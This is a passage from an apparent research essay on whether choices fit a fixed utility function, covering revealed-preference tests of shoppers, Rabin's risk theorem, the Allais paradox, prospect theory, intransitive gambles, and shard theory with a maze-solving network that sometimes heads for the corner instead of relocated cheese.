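where v is an option's value on its own and s is a constant. If two options have values of 4 and 3 and s is 1, the responses are 0.5 and 0.375. Add a third option with a value of 2, and they fall to 0.4 and 0.3. The ranking is the same, but the gap has shrunk from 0.125 to 0.1, so noise will cause more mistakes. This means that v can stay fixed while the signal we record changes with the menu.

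Normalisation of this kind predicts less decisive choices from a larger menu, whereas Bateson's starlings became more decisive. It also can't explain the jays, because it never changes the order of the options. Normalisation that affects some options more than others can change the order. *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization* attributes worms' inconsistent choices to normalisation in particular sensory pathways.

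Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not use economic values by default. A neuron's activity can rise with value because it tracks something that usually accompanies value, such as attention or the likelihood of a particular movement. An animal could also learn which action to take in each situation without scoring the options on a common scale. Such an animal might look like a utility maximiser in a familiar task but choose inconsistently in a new one, which would fit the results from both the trained monkeys and the wild jays.

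Grabenhorst and colleagues' results weaken that argument for trained monkeys, because a neuron that tracked only movement or only reward size would not respond equally to options the monkey was indifferent between. Attention is harder to rule out, since a monkey may attend equally to rewards it likes equally. A better test is to change a reward's value and see whether the animal's behaviour changes before it can relearn. Experiments of this kind with sodium-deprived rats have given mixed results. Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the salt lever at once, but rats in earlier experiments wouldn't work for salt until they had tasted it again.

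## Consistency and stable tastes in human shoppers

When prices change, shoppers face choices like those in the monkeys' juice experiments, because each purchase is a choice among all the baskets they could have afforded. In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat published the exact condition under which one utility function can explain every purchase in a list.

If a shopper buys basket X when she could have bought Y for the same money or less, X is revealed preferred to Y. A revealed-preference cycle is a chain of these comparisons that leads back to its starting point and includes at least one case where the rejected basket was strictly cheaper. Afriat's theorem is that a finite set of purchases at known prices fits some continuous utility function that ranks more above less if and only if it contains no such cycle. The absence of these cycles is called the generalised axiom of revealed preference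 (GARP). The requirement that more is better rules out constant functions, which fit any choices.

Suppose Clara and Dan each spend $10 a week on fruit:

| Shopper | Week 1 (apples $1, pears $2) | Week 2 (apples $2, pears $1) |
|---|---|---|
| Clara | 8 apples, 1 pear | 4 apples, 2 pears |
| Dan | 2 apples, 4 pears | 4 apples, 2 pears |

In week 1, Clara could have bought her week 2 basket for $8, so she prefers the basket she chose. In week 2, her earlier basket would have cost $17, which she couldn't afford, so her choices contain no cycle. If a is the number of apples and p the number of pears, one function that fits is

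u(a, p) = the smaller of a + 2p − 5 and 2a + p − 7.

Every basket she could afford in week 1 satisfies a + 2p ≤ 10, so its utility is at most 5, which is the utility of the basket she bought. Every basket she could afford in week 2 satisfies 2a + p ≤ 10 and has a utility of at most 3, which is again the utility of the basket she bought.

Dan fails. Each of his baskets cost $10 in the week he bought it and would have cost $8 in the other week. Both times he could have had the other basket and $2 worth of extra fruit, so a function that ranks more above less would need

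u(first basket) > u(second basket) > u(first basket).

Clara's function takes the smallest of several expressions, one for each purchase. An appendix to *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) uses the same construction for any set of purchases without a cycle. Other functions would also fit her purchases, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes of such data in general, so passing the test shows that Clara has some utility function over fruit but not which one. A more sophisticated test wouldn't find her inconsistent either, because according to the survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), GARP is the only consequence that maximising a well-behaved utility function has for purchases like these.

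### Near misses and easy passes

Most people who make many choices are inconsistent at least once, so it is also useful to measure how inconsistent they are. To compute the critical cost efficiency index, economists shrink every budget by the same factor e and count a basket as rejected only if it cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e at which no cycle remains. Clara's index is 1. Dan's alternatives cost 80% of his spending, so his index is 0.8, which can be read as wasting up to 20% of his money.

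The index depends only on the smallest mistake in a cycle. If one of Dan's two alternatives had cost $9.90 instead of $8, his index would have been 0.99, even though the other mistake would have been just as large. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, add up the losses instead. A trader who bought each basket at the prices where it cost $8 and resold it to Dan for $10 would make $4 on sales of $20, or 20%. If one basket cost $9.90 instead, the trader would make 10.5%.

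A high score means little if almost any choices would get one. Suppose shoppers pick a random point on each of the two fruit budgets. A cycle requires fewer than 3⅓ apples in week 1 and fewer than 3⅓ pears in week 2, and each has a one in three chance, so eight in nine shoppers would pass. If the week 2 budget were $25, every shopper would pass, because they could afford any week 1 basket in week 2 but no week 2 basket in week 1. A test has the power to detect inconsistent shoppers only if the budgets cross often enough.

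The test becomes even easier to pass with more goods. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that if the number of purchases stays fixed and relative prices keep varying, the share of possible choices that pass approaches 100% exponentially fast as goods are added. In one of their examples, a third good raises the share from 82% to about 95%. Choices fail only if they form a cycle, which requires the shopper to concentrate her spending, at some point, on goods that were relatively cheap at another time. Most ways to divide a budget among many goods spread it too thinly for that. With price variation like that in real grocery data, ten shopping periods and eleven goods are enough for 95% of possible choices to pass.

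We can make the test stricter by assuming more about the utility function. If a shopper values groups of goods separately, her choices within each group must be consistent as well. For 24 goods in six groups of four, Crawford and Tian find that this requirement cuts the share that passes over ten periods from nearly 100% to at most 7%. But a shopper who fails the stricter test may still have a utility function that doesn't divide goods into those groups.

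### What people score

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person divided points between two accounts 25 times, at varying exchange rates, and a computer then paid out one account at random. The efficiency index averaged 0.881. Younger, richer and better educated people scored higher. When the person who managed a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household had 15–19% more wealth, after the researchers controlled for income and education.

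Someone who always put every point in the left-hand account would get a perfect score of 1, even when points there cost more and the other account was just as likely to pay. Choi and colleagues therefore also calculated the score after adding a mirror image of each choice to the data, so that a perfect score required treating the two accounts alike. The average score fell to 0.733.

In a similar experiment, reported in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain 22 choices between two accounts. Their consistency scores averaged 0.941, whereas only 1.5% of simulated random choosers scored above 0.9. So this kind of test can detect inconsistency, and most people do far better than chance. They may still be following a simple rule. In a second experiment, for example, about a quarter of the participants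 chose near-equal splits whenever the two prices were similar, which can look like utility maximisation even if they never calculate utility.

Chen and colleagues also had two years of the same 1,055 customers' purchases. They combined these into monthly amounts of meat and vegetables and found an average index of 0.946, whereas random spending seldom scored above 0.9. Only 15.5% of the customers had no cycles at all. For a stricter benchmark, they kept each customer's monthly budgets and shuffled her own divisions of spending among them, which preserved her habits but broke any link with prices. Only 23% of customers scored clearly better than their shuffled data, compared with 77% in the experiment. The rest weren't necessarily inconsistent, because a customer who spends about half her budget on meat every month can have an ordinary utility function, and shuffling would barely change her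 score.

Customers who were more consistent in the experiment were no more consistent than other customers in the supermarket. This weakens the Dutch result as evidence of one general ability to choose well, although wealth and grocery shopping may depend on different skills.

Echenique and colleagues used two years of food purchases by 494 American households, grouped into 26 four-week periods. The purchases of 396 households contained at least one cycle, while random spending on the same budgets produced cycles in only three or four households. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) reanalyses the data, which cover 375 goods, and also finds cycles in 396 households. With so many goods, random spending is spread thinly and almost always passes the test, while real households buy a few favourites. Passing would therefore have been poor evidence of a utility function.

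The violations were small, with the typical money pump worth about 6% of food spending, or roughly $13 a month. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but shoppers with coupons sometimes paid less. Price errors of that size could explain all the violations, so the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that every household was maximising a utility function. Their test rarely rejects that hypothesis, but it still produced almost no evidence against it when they assumed much smaller errors.

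Crawford and Pless (2026) reported a much larger estimate of waste in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* They studied 1,664 Danish households that scanned the barcodes of their purchases during 2015, and concluded that households waste almost half of their day-to-day budgets. Unlike the earlier researchers, they analysed individual products on individual days. Combining products and days requires assumptions that can create or hide inconsistencies, but daily data have problems too. About 98% of the prices were missing, because the records include a product's price only on days when the household bought it. And a household that bought coffee on Monday may ignore cheaper coffee on Tuesday because its cupboard is full. Such stockpiling is one reason Echenique and colleagues combined purchases over four weeks. A fixed utility function could describe that household if the state included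 what was in the cupboard.

Crawford and Pless reply that an artefact of daily data would be unrelated to people's feelings, but stressed and anxious people made consistently better choices than others in similar circumstances. This only partly reassures me, because anxious people may also shop differently, for example by keeping less food at home.

### Whether tastes stay the same

Dan may not have made a mistake. Perhaps he loved pears in week 1 and apples in week 2. Afriat's theorem looks for one function behind all the purchases, so a change of taste can produce a cycle even if every choice was sensible when he made it. Choi and colleagues describe this with a hidden variable ω, so that the shopper maximises

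U(x₁, x₂; ω).

The choices pass the consistency test if ω stays fixed, but may fail if it changes. If they fail, the observer can tell only that no utility function over x₁ and x₂ fits them.

Echenique and colleagues tested whether tastes change with the seasons. People eat more ice cream in summer, and if they also like it more then, their summer and winter purchases should show larger violations of consistency. The average money pump was 1.5% between summer and winter and 2.2% between winter and spring, so there was no sign of a change in taste in summer. But shops tend to cut the prices of seasonal foods when demand peaks, and a shopper who buys more ice cream when it is cheaper creates no cycle, even if her tastes have changed.

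Chen and colleagues compared periods more directly by calculating the efficiency index for 2019 and 2020 separately, then for both years together. Combining the years lowered the index by 0.021, but combining two random halves of the same data lowered it by 0.019, so they found no clear change in taste. They did find a change between spring and autumn, where combining the seasons lowered the index by 0.012, compared with 0.009 for random halves. Customers leaned towards vegetables in spring, perhaps because vegetables are freshest then. A utility function over food and season could accommodate that, as Grace's function over balls and days did.

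Over longer periods, researchers have more often measured attitudes such as patience. In a two-year field study, Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger offered about 1,400 people choices between sooner and later payments. Average patience hardly changed, and people who took part twice gave fairly similar answers both times. Some people's answers did shift, but the shifts were unrelated to changes in their income, employment or family. Random error could account for some of these shifts. To explain any real ones with a fixed utility function, researchers would have to find some other variable that changed.

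### Music capital

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explaining differences in behaviour by prices, incomes and other circumstances. People who listen to a lot of music often come to want more of it, which looks like a change of taste. Stigler and Becker argued that listeners want music appreciation, which they produce from listening time and from "capital", the skill and experience gained from earlier listening. In their account, people listen more because each hour produces more appreciation as this capital grows, while their tastes stay the same.

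Suppose a woman has ten free hours a week and spends t of them on music. If her music capital is S, each hour produces S units of appreciation, and her utility is

u = 2√(S × t) + (10 − t),

where the last term is the value of her other activities. If she considers only the present week, she does best with t = S. With a capital of 1 she listens for one hour, and after some years, with a capital of 4, she listens for four. A function over hours alone would have to rank one hour above four in the first year and below it later. The function u never changes.

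Past consumption can also reduce the effect of later consumption. Stigler and Becker suggested that past heroin use reduces the euphoria a dose produces, so an addict needs more to get the same effect. This is similar to the idea, from research on homeostasis, that drug set points rise with each dose.

As with those set points, any behaviour will fit if we infer S from how long the woman listens. We could instead calculate S from a record of her past listening, with a rule such as

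new S = 0.9 × old S + 0.1 × hours listened this week.

Streaming services record what people listen to, and musical training can be tested with an exam. But we can't learn from these records how quickly musical capital fades, or whether an hour of jazz counts towards opera. If someone tires of a song after the hundredth hearing, a defender of the theory could say that this song builds negative capital. To test the theory, we would have to fit a rule for how capital builds and fades to some people's records and then use it to predict other people's listening, or give randomly chosen people a year of free concerts and see what they do when the tickets run out.

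Even a successful prediction wouldn't distinguish accumulated capital from an ordinary change of taste, since concerts could make people want more music in either case. The capital theory also predicts that people plan. A woman who expects to have many years to enjoy music should listen more now, as an investment, than an equally experienced woman who expects to lose her hearing. This difference matters for whether tastes "really" change, but it matters less for DragonGod's claim, because under either theory a fixed function may describe a listener if her state includes the effects of past listening.

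### Rewards that draw near

Some preferences change simply because time passes. Suppose a man can have $50 on day 10 or $80 on day 12, and values a payment at

amount / (1 + days to wait).

On day 0, the $50 is worth 50/11 ≈ 4.5 to him and the $80 is worth 80/13 ≈ 6.2, so he plans to wait. On day 10, the $50 is worth 50 and the $80 only 80/3 ≈ 26.7, so he takes the $50. If he had discounted by the same percentage every day, the ratio of the two values would have stayed the same and he would have stuck to his plan.

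Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen reported a reversal of this kind in 1998. They asked employees in Amsterdam to choose a healthy or an unhealthy snack for a particular time a week later, then let them choose again when the snack arrived. Many more people chose the unhealthy snack the second time, when they could eat it immediately. People who were hungry when they made the advance choice were also more likely to pick an unhealthy snack for the following week.

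Whether one fixed function describes the man depends on how we label the payments. If the outcomes are "$50 on day 10" and "$80 on day 12", his ranking reverses over time and no fixed function fits. If they are amounts and waiting times, the formula above fits on every day. We can measure waiting times, so we can test this function's predictions, but it assigns the same payment a different number each day.

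One way to tell these descriptions apart is to offer the man in the example a device that stops him from taking the $50. Someone who ranked the two payments the same way every day would have no reason to pay for it, but the man would pay on day 0 because he foresees that he will otherwise abandon his plan. In 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin found that when a Philippine bank offered customers a savings account that locked their money away and paid no extra interest, over a quarter accepted. Some of them may have wanted to protect the money from relatives rather than from themselves.

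Stigler and Becker's consumption capital doesn't explain the snack reversal well, because one week of eating adds little to a lifetime's experience of chocolate. A defender of fixed tastes could instead add temptation to the state, but would need to measure it by something other than how many people take the chocolate.

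## Human choices between gambles

Shoppers usually know what they are buying, so their purchases show only whether they rank baskets consistently. Choices between gambles can also show whether people rank options by expected utility, as DragonGod's definition of strong coherence requires. Economists have commonly assumed that people do, and that their utility function is over their total wealth. Wealth describes someone's circumstances at one moment, so this is a function over states in DragonGod's sense.

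Expected-utility theory explains risk aversion with a concave utility function, meaning that each extra dollar matters less to a person than the one before. Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, proved that if such a function explains why people turn down small bets, it also implies that they are absurdly cautious about large ones. For example, if a woman would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth, the theory implies that she would also turn down any bet with an even chance of losing $1,000, no matter how large the possible gain.

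To see why, we can divide her wealth into $110 blocks, counting up and down from what she has now. She turns down the small bet, so the next $110 is worth no more to her than the $100 she would lose, which is the upper part of the block just below her present wealth. Because her utility function is concave, the upper $100 of any block adds at most 10/11 of the utility that the whole block adds. The block above her present wealth is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as the block below it. She turns down the bet at every level of wealth, so the same is true of every pair of neighboring blocks.

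Let the first block above her present wealth be worth 1. However much she wins, the utility she gains is at most

1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11.

Going down, the blocks are worth at least 1.1, then 1.21, and so on. A loss of $1,000 takes away nine whole blocks, which are worth at least

1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁹ ≈ 14.9.

The loss outweighs any possible gain, so she turns down the bet.

The result doesn't depend much on her being cautious when she is very rich. Suppose she turns down the small bet only until she is $5,500 richer, and the value of an extra dollar stops falling after that. By the same arithmetic, she would still refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin toss unless she could win more than $57,000.

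Most people turn down the small bet, but nearly all would risk $1,000 for an even chance of winning $1 billion. Rabin and Thaler (2001) concluded in *Anomalies* that concave utility of wealth does not plausibly explain risk aversion in most applications.

### Replies to Rabin

*Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter, 2006) recounts a reply by Cox and Sadiraj that Rabin's theorem raises a problem for utility functions over wealth but not for those over income. Suppose the woman assigns a utility of x to a gain of x dollars and −2x to a loss of x dollars. She turns down the small bet, because 110 is less than 200, but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $3,000, because 3,000 is more than 2,000. The argument about blocks no longer works because she evaluates every bet from zero, so we learn only about her utilities near zero when she turns down the small bet at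 many levels of wealth.

This reply is legitimate, but it means her utility function is no longer defined over states, because two options that would leave her equally rich can have different utilities depending on how rich she was beforehand.

We might instead keep total wealth as the domain and give up expected utility. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) showed that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general theories of this kind. This suggests that the problem comes more from using total wealth than from averaging utilities. Rabin suspected that people are cautious about small bets mainly because of loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains.

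### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais published a different kind of problem for expected utility in 1953. In a common version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prize depends on the option you have chosen:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
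| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because A is certain, and D over C, because their chances of winning are almost the same and D's prize is much larger. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first choice requires

u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.89 u($1m), or 0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m).

The second requires

0.10 u($5m) > 0.11 u($1m).

No utility function over amounts of money satisfies both. The choices violate the independence axiom. A and B give the same prize as each other on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D, so under independence those tickets should not affect either choice. On tickets 1–11, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who chooses A over B should also choose C over D.

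Switching from wealth to gains and losses solves Rabin's problem but not this one. We could count regret as part of the outcome, as we did with the politeness of leaving the last apple. Suppose $1 million is worth 1, $5 million is worth 1.5, and winning nothing is worth 0, except to someone who has turned down a certain million, for whom it is worth −5. B is then worth 0.15 + 0.89 − 0.05 = 0.99, which is less than the 1 she would get from the certain million, while D is worth 0.15 and C only 0.11. We can also use these numbers to predict that she would give up the certain million for any chance of $5 million above about 92%. If she refused at 98%, we would have to change the numbers or drop the explanation.

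Allais meant his example partly as an argument about what rational people may prefer, but from the late 1970s decision theorists mostly used it as evidence about how people choose. That evidence is mixed. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, combined 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when researchers state each option as a simple list of probabilities. It tends to reverse when the risky option's probability is split equally between the best and worst prizes. A single figure for how often people make the Allais choices would therefore mostly reflect the design of the questions.

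Researchers also disagree about a related pattern, the common ratio effect. People choose first between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. In the second choice, each chance of winning is a quarter of what it was in the first, so expected utility theory requires the same preference in both. But many people choose the certain $3,000 in the first and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second.

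Noise can produce some of this switching, as it can with the monkeys' gambles. In the logit model, a person who chooses the certain $3,000 on 90% of occasions should choose the smaller prize only about 63% of the time in the second problem. If her errors are independent, she will switch from the smaller prize to the larger about 33% of the time and from the larger to the smaller about 6% of the time, even though she maximises expected utility apart from the noise.

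McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues therefore tested the effect by asking people to value options instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic evidence for it. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuation tests are also biased. They propose a stricter paired-choice test and prove that it is unbiased under common models of noisy choice. With this test, they find that the effect is still very common in existing data. In the example above, noise alone could not produce a clear majority for the larger prize in the second problem.

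### Prospect theory and a reference point that moves

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the best-known alternative, prospect theory, in 1979. It replaces final wealth with gains and losses from a reference point, which is often what a person has now, and replaces probabilities with decision weights. The value of a gamble is

V = w(p₁)v(x₁) + w(p₂)v(x₂) + … ,

where each x is a gain or loss and p is its probability. Kahneman and Tversky later estimated typical forms for the two functions:

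v(x) = x^0.88 for gains,
v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses,
w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61).

The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion. The function w makes a 1% chance count as about 5.5%, and a 99% chance as about 91%. The weighting function for losses is slightly different, but we can ignore the difference here.

This accounts for the bets in Rabin's theorem. Gaining $110 has a value of about 63 and losing $100 a value of about −129, so most people should turn down an even chance of either. For an even-chance bet to be acceptable, the possible gain has to be at least about two and a half times the possible loss, whatever the stakes, so a person who turns down $110 against $100 can still accept $3,000 against $1,000.

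The decision weights can explain the Allais choices. Under expected utility, choosing A and D would require $5 million to be worth both less and more than 1.1 times as much as $1 million. With the weights above, both choices fit if $5 million is worth between about 1.05 and 1.62 times as much. But the weights can also rank a gamble above a certain payment that is larger than any of its prizes. In a gamble with ten equally likely prizes from $90 to $99, each prize gets a weight of about 0.19. These weights add up to 1.86, so the formula ranks the gamble above $100 for certain. In 1992 Kahneman and Tversky published a cumulative version, which prevents this error by weighting the chance of winning at least a given amount.

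The function v is the same for every gamble, but the reference point can move. In a 1979 experiment, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine that they had received 1,000 Israeli pounds and could either take another 500 for certain or have an even chance of another 1,000. Most (84%) took the certain 500. Another group imagined that they had received 2,000 and had to choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Most (69%) gambled. Counting the initial money, both groups chose between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. A utility function over final wealth must rank the two options the same way in both problems, whether or not it is concave.

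A function over both final wealth W and the reference point r can rank them differently:

u(W, r) = v(W − r).

Like the function over a drug's level and its set point, this function never changes, but we can't use it to predict anything until we know where r is. Suppose a woman wins $1,000 in the morning and is offered an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $2,000 that evening. If she has got used to her winnings, the loss is worth −982 and the gain 803, so she declines. If she still counts the winnings as a gain, she compares a certain $1,000, worth 437, with an even chance of nothing or $3,000, worth about 483 after probability weighting, so she accepts. A rule such as "people adjust to a win within a day" would let us predict her answer.

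In the 1979 experiment, the wording of the question set the reference point. A defender of fixed utility can include the reference point in the agent's state, as the amount she currently regards as hers. But the fixed function then describes her only if it is combined with an account of how wording changes that amount. And like a monkey that weights probabilities, she still doesn't maximise an expected value. People who choose as prospect theory describes therefore fit DragonGod's claim, even if their attitude to gains and losses never changes.

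### Can people prefer gambles in a cycle?

Prospect theory gives each gamble a number, so its formula predicts transitive preferences for a given reference point. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, had already tried to produce cycles with these gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
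| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble appeared on a card that gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to overlook the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and choose the one with the bigger prize. He expected the same people to choose e over a, because e's better chance of winning was easy to see.

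Tversky invited 18 Harvard students to a preliminary session and kept the eight who showed this tendency. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times between each pair of gambles. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by his test. One student explained afterwards that he went by the prize when two gambles were close and by the chance of winning when they were far apart. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

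Tversky wanted to know whether reliable cycles were possible, and did not claim that they were typical. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne found an error in his statistical test and concluded that only one student's violation was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues later tested whether each student might have switched between transitive rankings, as the jays might have. The student above chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60%. If he was switching, he must have held both preferences together at least 30% of the time, and should have chosen a over e at least that often. He did so only 15% of the time, but with 20 choices per pair the shortfall could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Only one of the eight students clearly failed this test (p = 0.01), and another was on the borderline (p = 0.05).

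They also repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they had not selected in advance. Each student made 818 choices, including some between gambles with equal average winnings and others between gambles for prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Of the 54 sets of choices, two failed the test significantly, both from the same student, and 23 satisfied it perfectly. In simulations, the test detected about 77% of randomly chosen alternatives, so it was not too weak to detect failures.

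Regenwetter and colleagues' model is a good defence of transitivity, but it does little to support a fixed utility function, since a student who switches between rankings has no single function over the gambles. They illustrate the model with a professor who teaches in three buildings and always meets her student at the nearer of two places. A fixed function over distance describes her choices, but only because we know which building she is teaching in. To describe the students in the experiment the same way, we would have to find what determines which ranking a student uses at a given time.

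*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) compares two methods of testing transitivity, one of which assumes that people draw a ranking at random for each choice. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses Tversky's data and four replications, comparing transitive models with models in which people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in chances. The reanalysis covers 116 people, but there were no further data for 26 whom the original researchers had screened out. For 41 people, it finds strong support for a model that violates weak stochastic transitivity, relative to a model that allows any choice percentages. For 27, the supported model also violates the stricter limits that apply to someone who switches between transitive rankings.

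The best evidence in this reanalysis comes from a test in which Ranyard and colleagues used separate choices to predict which people would violate weak stochastic transitivity. The intransitive models had strong support for 20 of the 29 people predicted to violate it, but for only 5 of the other 31. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this difference. Some people therefore seem to compare gambles feature by feature, as the gray jays may have compared raisins and distances, and no utility function over single gambles can describe their choices.

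But Tversky designed these gambles to produce cycles, and a bad choice cost only a few cents. When he doubled the gaps between the chances of winning, the number of students who showed the pattern in a short test fell from 13 out of 36 to 6. A person who cycles between these gambles may have stable preferences between gambles that differ more.

### Comparing theories on thousands of gambles

A few carefully chosen gambles can refute a theory without showing how often its predictions are wrong. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) therefore collected choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than thirty times as many as in the largest earlier data set (*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*). They paid participants according to one randomly selected choice.

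For each theory, the researchers trained a neural network that was constrained by the theory's assumptions but could otherwise learn whatever fitted best. The expected utility network, for example, had to multiply each utility by its true probability and add up the results, but could learn a utility function of any shape. This makes the comparison fairer, because a theory doesn't score badly merely because somebody chose a poor formula for it. The researchers trained the networks on about 9,000 problems and tested them on about 1,000 others. Accuracy is the share of problems in which a model predicted the gamble that most participants chose.

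| Model | What determines a gamble's value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Utilities and true probabilities | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Utilities and decision weights | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two utility and two weighting functions, mixed according to both gambles | 84.15% |
| Context-dependent | Anything about both gambles | 84.81% |

Expected utility with a fixed utility function over gains and losses predicted the majority's choice in about four out of five new problems. Prospect theory correctly predicted about 9 more per 1,000 problems than expected utility did, and the unrestricted context-dependent model about 34 more. These differences are small, but the problems cover a wide range of gambles, whereas Allais and Tversky chose theirs to expose violations of expected utility.

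The possible prizes in both gambles were the context that mattered most. Letting the utility of a prize depend on the other prizes in its own gamble improved accuracy only a little. Letting it also depend on the prizes in the competing gamble, which is called menu dependence, improved accuracy a lot. Differences in noise between pairs, like those found when inmates compared rectangles, are unlikely to explain the whole gain, because on their own they would change the size of a majority but not which gamble won it.

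The mixture model shows how simple the context dependence might be. It has two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that is loss averse, and two weighting functions, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that exaggerates small ones. The largest and smallest prizes, and how much the prizes vary, best predict which utility function applies. When one gamble is better in every respect, the model doesn't use these functions and predicts a fixed rate of mistakes. The whole rule is fixed, but it takes pairs of gambles as input, so it isn't a utility function over outcomes. It is close to the contextual influences that DragonGod proposed.

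The main figures describe what most people chose, and a group's choices can seem to depend on context even if each member has a fixed utility function, just as diners' pooled choices can produce a cycle. Peterson and colleagues found similar results for individuals in a second set of 1,000 problems. When they adjusted the mixture model to each participant, its average squared error on new choices was 0.058, a modest improvement on the 0.063 for a standard form of prospect theory.

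In a 2024 analysis of the same data, Tobias Thomas and colleagues pointed out that when one gamble was plainly better, Peterson's online participants split more evenly between the options than people in a laboratory experiment had. They attributed this to extra noise in the online participants' decisions. Part of what the networks learned may therefore be how carefully people answer online. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, by Plonsky, Apel and a team that includes several of Peterson's co-authors, combines the two approaches.

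Context also seems to matter when the risk comes from another person's decision. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on people's first moves in more than 2,400 two-player games. The networks predicted those moves better than existing theories did, and people's reasoning depended on the game.

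## A neural network trained to find cheese in a maze

The neural networks in Peterson and colleagues' study predicted people's choices, but researchers also train networks that make choices themselves. These are easier to study than people or starlings because an experimenter can put the same network in thousands of situations and read or change any number inside it. In *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, DragonGod, who finds shard theory more plausible than fixed terminal goals, asked researchers to look inside agents trained by reinforcement learning and find out how coherent they are.

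Shard theory is an account of how rewards shape what a learner cares about. *Shard Theory*, an overview from 2022, illustrates it with a baby whose random movements happen to bring a lollipop to his tongue. The sugar sets off reward circuits he was born with. These circuits can't detect lollipops, so they strengthen whatever his brain had just been doing, including its response to a bright red disc. He becomes more likely to reach for the next red disc he sees and, if crying brought the lollipop within reach, more likely to cry. A shard is a learned influence like these that steers behaviour when something in the situation activates it.

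The theory makes predictions that don't follow from a fixed utility function. A learner should pick up several goals, because many things regularly accompany reward during training. Each goal should have more influence in situations like those where it was rewarded, so a change of situation can change a choice even if the possible outcomes stay the same. The overview's example is a person who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding bars, because the sight of alcohol activates a shard that is otherwise inactive. A fixed utility function over drunk and sober evenings would have to rank them the same way each time.

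However, the overview calls shards "what utility functions look like for bounded trained agents", not an alternative to utility functions. A ranking of all possible worlds is too big for a brain, so the brain stores a few terms of it. If the shards negotiated perfectly, they would act much like a maximiser of one blended function. DragonGod thinks the weights of the terms keep changing with the context, which would prevent this. The overview also guesses that shard theory will probably fail, and admits that the theory doesn't explain why people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older.

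### Moving the cheese

Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested some of these ideas on a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network starts at the bottom left of a maze. At each step, it receives a picture of the maze and either moves one square or stays put. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, and reaching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the run. Heading for the top-right corner therefore usually led to the cheese.

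Mini and colleagues then put the cheese anywhere in the maze. They analysed 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split at a "decision square". The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In many of the others it went towards the corner, and in some it reached neither.

The researchers tried to predict from each maze's layout whether the network would reach the cheese. The three most reliable predictors were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

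| Distances used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict cheese) | 71.4% |
| Both distances from the decision square | 75.9% |
| Cheese to corner, and steps to cheese | 81.7% |
| Cheese to corner, and straight line to cheese | 81.9% |
| All three | 82.4% |

The network was more likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was short. Mini and colleagues concluded that it pursues several goals, depending on the context.

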